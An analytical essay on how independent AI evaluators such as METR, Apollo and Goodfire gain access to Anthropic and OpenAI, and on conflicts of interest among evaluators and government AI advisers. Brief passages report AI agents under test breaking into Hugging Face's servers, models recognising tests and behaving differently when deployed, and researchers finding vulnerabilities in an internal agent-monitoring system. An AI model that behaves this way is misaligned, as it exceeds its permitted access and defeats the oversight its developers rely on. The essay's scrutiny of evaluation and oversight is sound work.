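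The independence condition lets a company pay its evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. METR is stricter and refuses payment. The ban on other significant business would mostly affect commercial firms. In September Anthropic announced that it was working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, covering model evaluations and adversarial testing. A consultancy like Accenture can also earn money by helping clients adopt AI models. If a significant part of that income came from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a harsh finding by Faculty could damage a much larger business than the evaluation itself, and Accenture would fail the forum's test.

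### What Anthropic agreed to give METR

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes earlier, informal trials of pre-release testing, for which companies gave METR some non-public access. Anthropic announced much broader access on 15 October 2026. Six METR researchers now have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

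According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

METR writes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

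Press accounts differ on what Anthropic can redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as grounds for redaction. Reuters and Infobae describe these as things METR doesn't get to see, which would leave little of them to redact. Infobae adds that Anthropic considers information about training and computing power commercially sensitive. If Anthropic can redact that too, it could remove the evidence for an assessment's conclusion while leaving the conclusion unchanged.

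Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One of its sources then said that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. METR had published its proposals the day before the announcement, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. So evaluators seem to have some bargaining power, at least when a company has publicly promised to give them access.

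#### The lower tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Middle-tier evaluators see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Bottom-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

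This arrangement conflicts with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Infobae, the company holds that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish what they observe without prior restraint. A bottom-tier evaluator doesn't have that freedom. It also has a reason to please Anthropic, which will read its work before deciding whether to promote it.

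Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't replace, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison for a different reason in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Krell is right that six people will miss things, but they will still see far more than anyone outside the company.

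### What METR could publish in November

METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows how much redaction can matter. METR spent about eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

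Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

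McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped another developer, and METR can't settle the question by describing the material. McCandlish also pointed out that this project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so the report doesn't show how Anthropic will use its powers under the October terms.

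METR has lost less information in other cases. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on access to four companies' most capable internal models, said that no other information important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted it. Those reports were about sabotage and AI agents escaping control, whereas the November report was about how Anthropic improves its models, a subject close to its most valuable secrets.

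METR's headline finding is a poor test of whether it went easy on Anthropic. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast can both alarm safety researchers and please investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. A remark by METR's Ajeya Cotra was more awkward for the company. She said that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

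METR (2026) gave better evidence of independence in May, when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems automating research. METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. The criticism relied on privileged access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had read five passages unavailable to the public, seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Despite the criticism, Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October. This is evidence against the theory that evaluators lose access when they find fault, though one case doesn't prove that criticism is always safe.

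### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on employees being willing to talk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research into its offices for six days to investigate, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), and METR published a detailed report in August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR team. About a month after the report came out, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

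OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. In a longer statement on 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never fired anyone for that.

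Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. According to the three researchers' open letter, as reported in AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny being the source of a news story about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive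 information policy* (2026).

Both accounts concern how the researchers handled information, and Korbak and Balesni agree that the explanation they received involved outside safety organisations. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was OpenAI's real motive. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means, so outsiders can't check its claim, and public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Both sides also have interests to protect, including OpenAI's reputation and business and the three researchers' careers.

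Whatever the truth, the dismissals give other employees a reason to say less to evaluators. An engineer who knows that a colleague was dismissed over conversations with METR, but not which conversations, can't tell what is safe to say. OpenAI could reduce the damage without reopening the case by publishing a clear list of what staff may share. Anthropic's October terms are better on this point because they let employees tell evaluators what they could tell a colleague, with named exceptions.

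### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post saying the agreements would also support the company's commitments under a White House accord on AI safety.

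In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni said that in the week he left, auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had promised.

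Publication rights vary a good deal among the two companies' arrangements, as Reuters and Mowshowitz describe them:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with redactions that it can dispute |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
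| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so.

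This rule could stop Apollo from presenting an engineer's mistaken guess as a fact about the company. But some important facts are known only to the people involved, such as whether a manager told a team to ignore a warning. OpenAI would have to confirm such an account against itself or leave Apollo to report that it had refused to. An employee who had followed the October dismissals might decide not to tell Apollo.

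METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, is still under discussion.

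There is only weak evidence that OpenAI made this agreement narrow in retaliation for a report that embarrassed it, since OpenAI invited METR back and the other evaluators also got narrow assignments. Still, the timing looks like what one would expect when an evaluator depends on a company for access. A company can also influence what the public learns without retaliating. If METR studies only one training run, the public doesn't find out what happened in the others, however honest METR is.

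#### Goodfire

Goodfire's work looks less like an independent assessment than the other three projects do. Goodfire will use its own analysis platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may still make the models safer, but calling it an assessment gives it credibility debugging wouldn't normally have.

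Goodfire also has financial ties to both companies. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion during the summer, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, which summarises a report by The Information. That was over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire has attracted attention because it gives one lab a stake in a company that works inside a rival. But a million dollars is a trivial sum for Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that the investment gives it any control. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire creates a bigger conflict, because Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI might pay them billions of dollars while Goodfire is assessing it. The two didn't reach a deal, but OpenAI could try again. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought they could make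 more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. This strategy keeps Goodfire independent of any single owner, but also gives it a strong incentive to please the developers it sells to.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has argued that the evaluators' independence is largely an appearance. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on 28 November 2026, traces money and staff moving between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded Guidelight, a forum member.

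Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He expected people to reply that particular donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or particular former employees had sold theirs. He answered that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust that structure.

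He is right that good intentions don't remove a conflict of interest, but a network of connections doesn't show how serious each one is. Someone who left OpenAI years ago and sold their shares has a much weaker conflict than someone waiting for a job offer, even though both appear as a line on a chart. The oil comparison also leaves out that many funders and staff of these organisations got involved because they thought AI was dangerous. That could bias them towards alarm, which is a reason for scrutiny too, but it is a different bias from wanting to protect the companies. (Bak-Coleman has views of his own on this. He calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank claim.)

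People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. After reading it, he wrote a second, more specific critique on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The standard is about 19 pages long and has 39 references. By his count, around a third of them are to the forum members' own work, and he found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

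#### Recent jobs and job offers

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors while evaluating it. An evaluator who recently left the company, or who hopes to join it soon, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals have dealt with this problem for years. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

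- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His recent employment doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- Luke Hewitt had been a consultant to OpenAI and a contributor to its documentation of the GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

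The job talks are the most serious of these conflicts, because someone negotiating for a job has a reason to please the company during the evaluation itself. The former employee and the consultant might have kept some loyalty or resentment from a past relationship. The job talks also happened during a project where Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment because they couldn't see the evidence.

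In METR's favour, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR apparently volunteered this information without the checklist asking for it. Some of its researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the data, so one person could hardly have dictated the result. METR says its policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. In that policy, it also tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. By that test, the evaluator should have stepped aside from any part of the work that called for much judgment, because readers can discount a biased opinion only if they know which parts of the report it affected.

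Cunningham's website mentions both jobs, so nobody hid the move. The forum could fix the gap in the checklist by adding a question about the past few years and another about job discussions.

#### Relatives, friends and rival companies

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse or equivalent partner. Bak-Coleman invented a case to show the conflicts this leaves out. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then assesses her company while she offers him a job. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of his conflicts.

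AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and an honest evaluator in that position would surely have to mention his sister. But people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, which is why checklists include particular relationships. AEF-1 would be much better if evaluators had to consider the relationships listed in Coefficient Giving's policy, such as friends and mentors, and publish a short description of the serious ones.

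The standard also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with Goodfire, but concedes that there is no public sign that Anthropic controls it. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it. In medicine, the two main American heart associations go further by barring panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer from voting on the affected recommendations, though these members may join the discussion.

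#### Future access and donors' shares

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with companies using future access as leverage over evaluators. Adding a disclosure question wouldn't help, because readers can already guess that any evaluator hoping to work with a company again has an interest in staying on good terms with it. The September letter comes closer to a remedy by calling for protection against retaliation, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding, and a company can retaliate without either by letting an agreement expire. Longer fixed terms would help more, because an evaluator with two guaranteed years could publish harsh findings in the third month and keep working.

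He also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Banning all donors who hold stakes in these companies might leave evaluators with very little money, and the ban would be hard to apply now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares. Requiring major donors to say whether they hold a large stake would be a small burden.

### What evaluators can learn only from inside

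The case for tolerating these conflicts of interest is that outsiders can no longer find out what they need to know. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that could recognise tests and deceive people might behave well in every test and then act differently in real use, so evaluators need to look inside the model and at how the company trained it. Apollo Research adds that a third party can make a company's claims more credible by studying secret material and publishing only its conclusion. This is a good argument, although Apollo benefits if companies accept it.

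METR's work suggests that evaluators can learn more when AI companies give them access the public doesn't have. Anthropic had published an estimate, with one of its models, that progress was running at 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR reached a higher figure, partly because it had data on unreleased Anthropic models. Anyone who looked only at the public models could have argued that progress hadn't sped up much. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar success at OpenAI, working with someone from Redwood Research. An evaluator with only a public account couldn't have tried either attack.

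When an evaluator publishes a conclusion without the evidence, readers have to trust it, and its dependence on the company for access is a reason to trust it less. SaferAI and academic critics have no access for a company to take away, and readers can check their claims against the published documents. But if a company leaves something out of those documents, these critics may never know. It makes sense to use outside critics to debate what companies have published and embedded evaluators to find out what they haven't, without treating either as a complete audit.

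Embedded evaluators could make their reports easier to trust by publishing what they asked to see and what they received. OpenAI has already admitted that METR wanted a broader assignment, and METR has called for transparency about limits on access. If every evaluator listed the requests a company refused, readers could see which subjects the company kept closed to evaluators and whether refusals increased after a critical report. An evaluator might hesitate to annoy its host by volunteering such a list, so the forum should require one from every evaluator.

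Apollo also argues that outside assessment works only if it becomes the norm across developers, because evaluators can then spread their expertise over several companies. This would also make evaluators less dependent on any one company for access. If one company shut METR out, METR could continue at the others, and the company would have to explain why its rivals still let METR in. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators, and either could stop using them.

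## What ties link government AI bodies to the companies and funders?

METR can inspect Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it, whereas a government could require access by law. But governments also need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for the companies, invested in them or relied on grants from the same few funders.

### The US criminal statute and its exceptions

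Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. According to govinfo's *Title 18*, the ban applies when an official takes part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" and knows about the financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The statute also covers the finances of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners, of any organisation the official helps to run or works for, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job. It doesn't list siblings or close friends. An official in job talks with Anthropic, as the METR evaluator was, would normally have had to step aside.

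The matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, according to a summary in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) from the Office of Government Ethics, which advises the executive branch on conflicts of interest. The office's regulations treat a rule aimed at one industry as a particular matter, but not a broad policy aimed at many different groups. So a decision about Nvidia's export licences would count, while a plan to promote AI throughout the economy might not, even if it made an AI investor much richer.

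Officials can also get a waiver if whoever appointed them decides, in writing and in advance, that the financial stake is too small to be likely to compromise their work. Temporary advisers on federal advisory committees can get a second kind of waiver, which requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. In both cases, the person who wanted to hire the adviser makes the decision, and members of the public can ask for a copy of the waiver.

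A special government employee is a temporary official expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 208 applies to these employees, but Section 209, which bars officials from taking a private salary for their government work, does not. Congress relaxed the rules for them because experts might refuse to give up a career for a few months of advising.

### David Sacks

David Sacks tested the limits of these exceptions. Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He worked unpaid as a special government employee and, at his own request, kept his job at Craft.

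Sacks sold investments to take the post. The White House said that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets and were selling stakes in AI companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI. It said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of the holdings that could raise a conflict-of-interest concern. It also gave him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, and posted the memo for the AI waiver online in June 2025 (Axios, 2025).

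That November, The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. His waiver had labelled 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 companies had "AI" in their names.

The number 449 is less damning than it sounds, because by 2025 many software companies advertised some AI feature, and a small stake in one of them gives its owner little reason to bend national policy. The seriousness of the conflict depends on how much the stakes are worth, which Sacks's public filings don't disclose. Without those values, the White House's 99% figure is also hard to assess. The remaining stakes are largely in start-ups, which can become worthless or enormously valuable, like the small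 biotechnology company in the National Academies committee's example.

In Sacks's crypto waiver, the White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of his own investments, but held that his private crypto stakes were insubstantial because they made up under 3.8% of his investment assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, quoted the waiver in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted. A test based on percentages lets richer officials keep larger stakes. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is $38 million.

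In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to an advance pardon. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money because he had to sell promising investments, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the office had decided which kinds of AI company he needed to sell.

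The sales may well have been expensive, but a conflict of interest depends on what an official still owns. The point about the ethics office is also weaker than it looks, because the crypto waiver doesn't include the office's opinion. According to Warren's letter, it states only that the White House consulted the office and that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had also fired the office's Senate-confirmed director. Warren later co-sponsored a bill that would have required the office's agreement before such a waiver took effect, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Warren (2025).

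#### Did his investments change policy?

Sacks opposed limits on AI chip exports and grew close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of those chips. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get hold of the technology. Analysts thought Nvidia could earn as much as $200 billion.

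Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, claims that he held investments in the company that builds Nvidia's chips. Both could be right if he had sold those investments by then, but his filings omit the sale dates.

The *Times* also reported that Sacks had a stake in Anduril, a defence company. Sacks had helped write the administration's AI plan, which promoted military uses of AI, and Anduril won a $159 million Army contract two months after the plan was published. Anduril replied that its relationship with the Army was older than the plan, and the timing alone doesn't show that the plan led to the contract.

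It would be easier to prove that Sacks gave his industry access. All-In, a podcast he hosts with other investors, asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a July 2025 AI summit with Trump. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to stop the podcast from being the summit's only host. Hoffman says the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the summit.

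None of this proves that Sacks would have given different advice without his investments. He argued that America would beat China by getting the whole world to use its technology, and plenty of people with no AI investments agree. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment." If Bannon is right, selling every share wouldn't have helped much. An adviser who has spent his career among technology investors may sincerely share their outlook, which is the kind of influence Kwak described among bank regulators.

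#### The 130 days

In September 2025 Warren and seven other lawmakers wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have passed the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. That was barely possible, because Sacks had said he would spend half his time in Washington, and half the weekdays in a year is 130, which is the limit. Any day in California with more than trivial government work would also have counted.

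Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that Sacks was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out, but an unnamed presidential adviser said in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that he would remain AI czar. Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The Revolving Door Project counted 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The council is a federal advisory committee, so any member who serves as a special government employee can get the more lenient waiver.

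Sacks also seems to have kept his influence after leaving his old job. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that in May Trump postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks passed on the industry's concerns. Limiting an adviser's days in office does little to limit his influence if the president still consults him afterward.

### Staff on a funder's payroll

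Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving whose main donors had a stake in Anthropic, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that places technology experts in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, permits such arrangements.

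Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found more than a dozen of these AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI while he was working on a plan to require licences for advanced AI development.

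Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that the funder's backers could gain from. He described the programme as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. That goes too far, because Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with ties to two AI companies, and most of its money came from Facebook stock. Stretton's rule is more persuasive, because a senator's office that gets a free expert will tend to take up the subjects the expert knows about, and a funder can influence legislation just by choosing which subjects to pay for.

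Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates needn't share any particular worldview. This makes his claim about screening a little harder to accept. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

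His best argument is that Congress has too few technical staff of its own, and that without such staff corporate lobbyists would overpower it. He said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress could make them less necessary by paying for its own experts. Until then, each office could name any outside organisation that pays a member of its staff, along with that organisation's funders.

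### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House.

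In the same month as the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott was circulating a proposal to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document wasn't final. He also said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. According to him, RAND had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship for conflicts, and Matheny had no financial stake in Anthropic.

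In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests, which was close to what RAND researchers had been recommending. So a funder's money went to a think tank that helped draft a federal rule. But the timing doesn't show that the grants changed anyone's views at RAND. The order also imposed duties on Anthropic and OpenAI, so it's hard to call it capture by the companies without showing that the reporting rules helped them more than they burdened them.

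The network has since lost much of its influence over federal policy. Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, and Congress never adopted the licensing plan. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants while sitting on Anthropic's board, left the board in 2024.

### The AI safety institutes

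Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both recruited from the same small community of AI researchers and investors. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the UK institute, had invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building large general-purpose models. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and founded the research group that METR grew out of. He gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust to take the job.

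These people could hardly have learned to test frontier models anywhere else. Selling shares and resigning from boards deal with their financial interests, but they still have former colleagues at the companies and may want to work there again. A rule against testing a former employer's models for a year or two after leaving would help, provided the institute had enough other qualified staff.

Like METR, the British and American institutes also depend on companies for access, because neither can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. As late as April 2024, many companies hadn't shared theirs. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed testing agreements with the US institute that August. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can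 demand documents, run its own evaluations and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Companies also help fund the UK institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and backers that included Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, when the total reached about £27 million, so roughly a fifth came from one company whose models the institute tests. The money doesn't pay for those tests, and companies ought to help fund research on the risks they create. But the institute now has a new reason to keep its donors happy. It could remove most of that reason by asking for multi-year contributions that a company can't withdraw.

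#### Pressure from the White House

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The same office is now expected to look for flaws in American models and defend the companies that make them. Congress voted in 1974 to break up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

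In October 2026 the administration renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An elected president is entitled to direct the executive branch, and closer contact could lead somebody powerful to read the test results. But a White House that has promised faster AI development might also want to see bad results before the public does, or might discourage staff from looking for them.

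### Advisers and panels outside the United States

In Britain, Matt Clifford was both an investor and a government adviser. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, and then advised the prime minister on AI. His publicly recorded interests include Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded and which invests in new technology companies, and ARIA, the government research agency he chaired. His plan called for more computing power and wider use of AI in public services, which would help many start-ups. As with Sacks, it is therefore important to know what he owned and which decisions he stayed out of, but a list of interests covers only what he owned.

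The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so a researcher on leave from Google would have trouble qualifying. Members must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The 2025 General Assembly resolution that created it requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. Relying on disclosure lets in more people with inside knowledge, but leaves readers to work out how far a declared tie might have affected the panel's conclusions. That is a reasonable trade-off for a body that summarises published research, but would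 be a poor one for a body that decided whether a model was safe to release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

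The one-page document asks each company to do four things:

1. monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it;
4. put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the controls and getting problems fixed.

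The accord is voluntary and not backed by law, though Trump called it "morally binding". On legislation, the signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A company that quietly dropped its auditor would break no rule in the accord that a court could enforce, although it might get into trouble for deceiving the public if it falsely claimed to have one.

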